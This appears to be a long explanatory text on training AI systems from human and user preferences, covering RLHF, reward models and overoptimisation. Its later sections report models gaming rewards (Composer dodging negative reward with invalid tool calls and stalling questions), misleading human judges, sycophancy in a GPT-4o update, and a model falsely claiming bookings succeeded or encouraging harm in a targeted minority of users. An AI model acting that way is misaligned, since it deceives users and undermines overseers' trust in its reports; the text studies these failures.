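Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people judging language model responses interpreted the same principles differently, and other studies in which people overrode their own judgement to teach the system better norms. They argue that researchers should treat comparisons as survey answers, which depend on the question and the setting.

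Theory can at least show how much harm imperfect answers do. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers several sources whose answers depart from the ideal by a limited total amount. The paper proves a lower limit on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning, that holds for every method. It also proves an upper limit for its own method, and both limits grow in the same way with the total departure.

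People sometimes answer "can't tell" instead of choosing, and the studies of the delivery game discarded these answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In the teaching experiment, the control group gave this answer to 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 in the group taught regret and 3 in the group taught summed reward. The numbers are small, but the skipped pairs are probably not a random sample. If people skip the hardest decisions, the reward model learns least about them. If people follow a rule that always gives an answer, their choices may not show their doubt.

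### Why the simple model survives

The summed-reward model is much easier to fit than the regret model. To calculate regret, a program has to find the best possible behaviour under its current reward function, and this changes whenever it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated the calculation with a library of policies prepared in advance, using a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. This is feasible on a grid but difficult with a neural network and a complex robot. Contrastive preference learning avoids the calculation but does not produce a reward function.

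The simple model also works reasonably well when its assumption is wrong. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that if people choose by regret, maximising the learned numbers still leads to an equivalent best policy, although the paper uses contrastive preference learning to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning. If people choose by summed reward, the numbers are rewards, and an agent that always picked the action with the highest number could be too short-sighted. A designer who doesn't know how people choose therefore has good reason to treat the numbers as rewards, provided the task has a fixed length or the data include what happens after it ends.

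The two formulas give identical predictions if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Most training of language models uses comparisons between single responses to the same prompt, and there too the same program fits either interpretation. According to Knox and colleagues, regret explains this training better. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each response ended the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, but makes sense if they are advantages.

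## How do the same signals train language models?

A language model is an agent in much the same way as a program that plays Atari. The state is the text so far, an action is choosing the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. The trainer compares answers, rather than clips, for the same request, called a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits a reward model to these judgements, as Christiano and colleagues did, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

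### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Contractors read a short extract from a book and chose the most positive, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. People preferred the continuations from models trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 choices did about equally well.

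Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 choices the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The contractors preferred these copies to summaries written by people, although they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The instructions had told them to penalise mistakes but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some contractors checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

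Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked more closely with their contractors, training them, answering their questions in a chat room and continually checking whether they agreed with the researchers. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

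InstructGPT extended the method to almost any request. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This comparison favors the method because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. In a fairer comparison, with a model of GPT-3's size trained on human demonstrations, people still preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time.

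The AI company Anthropic trained its assistant on about 162,000 comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), contractors chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In most sessions they chose the more helpful answer, but in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one, which the reward model learned to score lower. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the models roughly once a week on new comparisons, so that the contractors were judging recent versions.

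Contractors preferred the final assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. They also report that contractors did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

### One score for a whole answer

In the Atari experiments, the reward model scored every step. For text, it takes the prompt and the complete answer and produces a single number, so the language model gets no score from it until the last token. Because InstructGPT's answers could be up to 1,000 tokens long, one number may have to cover hundreds of actions, which makes credit assignment as hard as in chess.

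The four projects left most of this work to the learning algorithm. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used a policy gradient method with a critic that predicts, after each token, what the final score will be. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 before a sentence with an invented fact and 0.2 after it. The algorithm responds to the drop by making those tokens less likely, even if the rest of the summary is good. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, so it didn't have to learn what a good summary looks like from scratch.

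The discount factor is 1 within an answer, so the first token gets as much credit for the final score as the last, but training still ignores the rest of the conversation.

Giving each answer a single score also prevents the constant that comparisons can't determine from changing which answer is best. The constant is added once to every answer's score, regardless of the answer's length.

The biggest difference from Atari is that a language model starts out having learned to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, whereas an Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random. Stiennon and colleagues trained their model on 200 to 300 billion tokens before anyone compared its summaries. Developers then usually train the model to imitate demonstrations, about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT. By the time people start comparing its answers, the model can write fluent answers of many kinds,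 and people only have to show it which kinds they want.

The reward model also starts with knowledge of language, because it begins as a copy of a language model whose last layer is changed to produce a score instead of the next token. This is probably why 5,000 choices were enough to teach a style. Earlier research had found that models trained to predict text could learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones with very few labelled examples.

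### A penalty for drifting away

The language model doesn't maximise the reward model's score alone. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise this objective:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))] + c × average of log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The probability of that answer is π(y|x) under the model in training and π₀(y|x) under the model before reinforcement learning. The last term uses z, a piece of text from the original training data. β and c set the weights of the second and third terms.

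The second term penalizes answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Suppose training makes each of an answer's 100 tokens 10% more probable. The whole answer becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as probable. The penalty is the natural logarithm of that number, 9.5, multiplied by β. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, which makes the penalty 0.19, so the change is worth making only if it raises the answer's score by at least 0.19. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose an answer that scores 0.19 higher than another 55% of the time.

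Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is called the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty on it has several uses:

- It keeps the model near the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.
- It keeps answers varied, because a model that always gave one favourite answer would differ greatly from its starting point.
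- In the experiments on style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since contractors judged only how positive or descriptive it was.

The penalty also limits how much the model can improve. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence.

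The third term keeps training the model on its original task of predicting text. Without it, InstructGPT got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding it greatly reduced these declines and made little difference to how much people liked the answers. Direct preference optimisation optimises the first two terms without training a separate reward model.

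### How far a judgement stretches

During reinforcement learning, the reward model takes the trainer's place and scores far more answers than people could read in the time:

| Project | Human judgements | Answers scored in training | Answers per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 choices among four | 2 million | 400 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 choices among four | 2 million | 33 |
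| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons of two | 1 million | 15 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 rankings of four to nine | 256,000 | 8 |

The last row makes InstructGPT's labels look scarcer than they were. Its contractors ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 answers, about as many as the reward model later scored. But most of the ranked answers came from earlier versions of the model, and the prompts used for reinforcement learning had no human labels. The teaching was also sparse relative to the model's actions, because a ranking doesn't show which tokens made an answer better.

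Rankings save reading time because the contractor reads the prompt only once. Nine answers produce 36 pairs, but they can be ranked in only 362,880 orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information. The pairs overlap so much that the reward model overfitted (fitted its training data too closely to predict new choices well) after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together as separate examples. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

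Reward models trained on these judgements can also predict choices by new people and about new kinds of text. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgements of four groups of contractors, and the models predicted a fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. In another project, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts agreed with people's choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another.

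The reward model improves slowly as people label more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Contractors had already spent thousands of hours making the comparisons.

### Signals from ordinary use

People who use a language model also judge it, without pay, when they click a thumbs-up, accept a suggestion, or delete what the model wrote. These signals resemble the rewards that Cobot's users gave, but a popular product collects far more of them.

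*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to an answer with a "Love" emoji. Meta combined this model's score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, because emoji reactions are rare and some users give misleading ones. Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test against the old model. This shows that the training worked as intended, but counting the same emoji doesn't measure whether the answers were more useful.

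Code completion provides a clearer signal. The Tab feature in Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company turned this response into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer has a 40% chance of accepting, a suggestion earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average, which is better than showing nothing. With a 10% chance, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The two options earn the same on average when the chance is 25%.

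Cursor uses the user's response directly as the reward, without a reward model. Its policy gradient method needs responses to the current version of the model, so the company keeps releasing new versions to its users. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so a shortage of feedback is unlikely.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Programmers benefited mainly from being interrupted by fewer unwanted suggestions.

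Developers still have to decide how to interpret a suggestion that the user ignores. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system built on Continue, another coding tool. If the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, the program records a rejection, even if the user has just left the room. Acceptance can also mislead, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete most of it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a measure that allows for this, the number of characters that users accept and keep. With a new model in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, that number rose by 20%, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

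Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if the results aren't noticeably worse.

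In a live comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small for so much data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in how Cursor collected rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of sessions with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward again.

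TAMER also skips the update when it receives no signal, but an agent that chooses actions using only the next expected signal has less incentive to avoid feedback. A model that maximises its total reward can learn to act in ways that prevent feedback.

### What people still judge

By 2026, programs and other AI models provided many of the rewards that once came from contractors. Coding is the clearest example. According to Jackson and colleagues, models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments, where a program can check the work, for instance by running tests. The result of that check is an environment reward, like the one in the nine-square grid. The models also learn from real users' feedback, because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

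GitHub uses an automatic grader to train the model that suggests edits in Copilot. The model first learned from labelled examples of good edits, but these couldn't teach it what makes an edit bad. The grader scores the model's suggestions, so the model can also train on a much larger amount of unlabelled code.

Tests can't measure everything a programmer cares about. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task both matter to users, but that existing benchmarks measure them poorly. Human feedback will probably stay useful longest for qualities like these.

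AI judges replaced people early in labeling harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, a model judges which of two answers is less harmful, following a list of written principles. The principles serve as a rubric, or list of criteria, for the judge. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

An AI judge usually depends on human judgements indirectly. For example, the judge that Asghari and colleagues used in their tests of efficient questioning had learned from human feedback. Such a judge extends human labels to more cases, much as a reward model does, and it can pass on the same mistakes.

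Most large assistants probably combine all these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model first imitates ideal answers written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, its rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't say how it weights these signals or which ones come from people.

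The weight given to each reward matters a great deal. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward, along with several other changes. It began withdrawing the update within days because ChatGPT had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal.

People also judge the finished model. OpenAI's staff try out each new version in conversation, and the company then tests it with a small group of users. Before the April update, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic tests and the users' responses looked good, and OpenAI released the update. The company later said it should have given more weight to the testers' impressions.

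Less public information is available about who taught the newest models what. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text produced by other models. The system cards, or reports that accompany each release, for Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both still include a section on crowd workers. So people still seem to be part of the process, though probably a smaller part than in 2022, when they compared answers at every turn of a conversation.

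As models take on longer tasks, their users will have fewer chances to respond. Composer's users usually react to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Users would then judge a complete result, so each response would be more informative, but it would also have to cover hours of the agent's actions.

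## What goes wrong when an agent optimises its trainer's judgement?

A user who comes back after several hours to rate finished work can easily overlook a fault in it, and training on that rating makes the fault more common. An agent can also earn undeserved approval when the reward model gives a high score to behaviour that no trainer has judged, or when the trainer sees everything the agent did and likes it even though it harms them, as flattery can.

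It matters which of these has happened. More comparisons can correct a reward model, but if trainers can't see a fault, more comparisons only teach the reward model to overlook it as well. (Positive circuits are a separate problem, because each piece of praise may be deserved and the trouble comes from adding it up.)

### When the reward model has no data

The endless rallies in Pong came from a reward model that had learned only from a beginner's play. Language models can also learn to write answers unlike any that people have compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects the quality of the answers.

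Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the study replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model to score well with a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

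They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, and using best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is chosen. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

Two formulas describe the gold score, measured from the original model's average. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

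best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means an earlier fall. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score changes like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
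| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The answer the proxy scores highest out of a million would on average be worse than the one it scores highest out of 100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

For true quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers move away from the training data. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then only 1 point above it in true quality, on average, but a higher score still means a better answer. Errors can get worse if, for instance, the proxy learns to reward length because longer answers are better throughout the training data. It may then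 go on rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance.

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before the program has finished one full pass through its comparisons.

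Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence, K. In their model, it can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is how much the quality of answers varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons make the logarithm about 8.7. Letting the KL divergence grow beyond 8.7 can't raise the limit, but it risks overoptimisation. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 13.3, but would increase the largest possible gain by only 24%.

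In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well with the smallest proxies. The exact law may not hold for RLHF with human labellers, because an AI model supplied the labels and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model.

### Penalties, fresh labels and ensembles

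In Gao and colleagues' tests, the usual penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score a model reached at a given divergence. It just stopped the model from drifting as far, much as ending training early would, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is useful if the developer knows where quality peaks, but outside a simulation the developer has no gold model to measure this with.

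Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they cover the answers the model has learned to write. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. Each doubling of k would add the same amount, so four rounds would add 1.39 × β × d and eight would add 2.08 × β × d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small models. In each round, a larger reward model labelled preferences between new answers to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model being trained learned only from the newest labels. This suggests that newer labels helped, not just more of them. Training on the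 labels from all rounds worked best.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Language models that restarted from the original version each round did well, but those that continued from an overoptimised version often couldn't recover, even with a better reward model, so there is reason to keep old versions.

Another remedy is an ensemble of reward models, which helps if they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, mostly on human preferences. These were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two that had started from separately trained language models disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

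Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially if each model had started from a different language model. But they could not correct mistakes that all five shared. For example, assistants learned to overuse stock answer formats, and summarisers became too wordy when rewarded for quality and too brief when rewarded for factual accuracy. The models probably shared these mistakes because they had all learned from the same judgements. If people tend to prefer a certain format, every reward model will learn to reward it.

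### When the trainer can't see the fault

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model is right by definition, but a human trainer can be wrong. In OpenAI's 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand, the trainers watched through one camera and couldn't judge depth, so they approved when the hand only seemed to grasp a ball. Even if the reward model had predicted their choices perfectly, the robot would still have learned the wrong behaviour.

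OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This took little effort and helped the trainers judge better without asking them for more judgements. But someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything, and the lines only help with mistakes about depth.

With text, the hidden fault may be an invented fact or a bug. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes such faults harder to spot. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the work they were judging came from before or after RLHF.

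| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

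The answers became hardly any more correct. When they argued for a wrong answer, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were more tangled, yet often passed all the tests the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't putting in less effort.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. If they are right, the models did fool the judges, but ordinary RLHF might not have produced such models. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

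Even without bugs, the programming reward looks weak, because a program can pass two simple tests and still be wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Rewarding correctness works only if the developer already has correct answers or thorough tests.

For other tasks, researchers have proposed giving the judge more help. An AI model could divide the work into smaller parts, generate test cases or write a critique. Two models could also debate the answer in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods didn't test them on the subtle, misleading errors that judges most need help with.

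### When users like what harms them

People sometimes reward an answer that is bad for them even when nothing about it is hidden. This seems to have happened with ChatGPT's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

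In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. In a second account, it added that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The changes involved users' thumbs ratings, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thinks the thumbs ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

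None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The trial with a small group of users couldn't make up for this because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would do well on those.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over honesty or personality problems even if users liked the new version, to let volunteers try some versions first, and to announce even small updates. These measures should make a repeat easier to catch, but they don't stop users from rewarding flattery.

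### Measuring sycophancy

A sycophancy test has to pick which kind of sycophancy to count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares models at different stages of training on three measures:

- how often a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one after the user objects
- how often it agrees with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology
- how often it goes too far in protecting the user's self-image

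A model might stand by its factual claims and still flatter people about their life choices, so a good score on one measure is weak evidence of good scores on the others.

The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. Some of the first answers were presumably wrong, so changing those may have been an improvement. The paper also criticises SycEval, the benchmark for the first of the three measures, for varying the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers also usually have an AI model do the scoring, often without checking whether people would see the same answers as sycophantic.

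### Manipulating the few

A good average score can hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see this and tended to react badly if the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another task, users talked about personal problems, and some rewarded the model for encouraging drug use or violence. The model began to do so within a few rounds of training, although it had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at first.

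In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model could read a short description of each user, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. The other users' ratings didn't correct this because they rated only the answers they received themselves. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

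Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. They added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

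These results are hard to apply directly to real people because the researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward harmful answers. The study shows what a model can learn if some users respond this way, but not how many people do.

### Asking again later

People might judge better once they know how things turned out. A user may like hearing that a risky plan is brilliant, then give a very different rating a month after trying it. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but its two accounts don't include a test of this.

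One task in the Williams study shows that delaying the rating a little may not be enough. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided and rated the model's later answers. By design, users who went ahead had a good experience at first, so the model learned to leave out the risks and encourage the harmful choice. Users could take the first effects into account in their ratings, but the more important consequences would come much later.

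A rating given much later brings back the problem of credit assignment, because it may reflect dozens of conversations and everything else that has happened in the user's life. It could also reward a model for gradually changing what the user wants. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is not very reassuring.

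### Do these failures grow with ability?

Some evidence suggests that these are ordinary engineering faults. Overoptimisation follows fairly regular curves, and developers can reduce it with larger reward models and fresh labels. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, quality peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model, and the larger model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. OpenAI fixed the robot hand problem by adding a few lines to the image to help evaluators judge depth, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

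The opposing view is that a more capable agent will be better at finding whatever its judge overlooks. Gao and colleagues themselves warn against extrapolating from their curves. They compared only two sizes of language model, neither of which could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they expect the pattern may break down once models can. They also mention experiments in other reinforcement learning tasks where reward hacking appeared abruptly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early evidence that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

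The disagreement is largely about whether judges will improve as fast as the agents they judge. The engineering view has the best support for reward models, which a developer can enlarge along with the language model. Gao's comparison can't show whether human judges will keep up, because its gold judge could never be fooled. A person's eyesight and patience don't improve with the next model, so whether people keep up depends on tools that help them judge. These tools have had little testing against errors that are meant to be hard to see.

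Developers also have to notice a failure before they can fix it. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within two days of the full release because it reached so many people. A model that manipulated one user in fifty, and received a thumbs-up each time, could go unnoticed for much longer.
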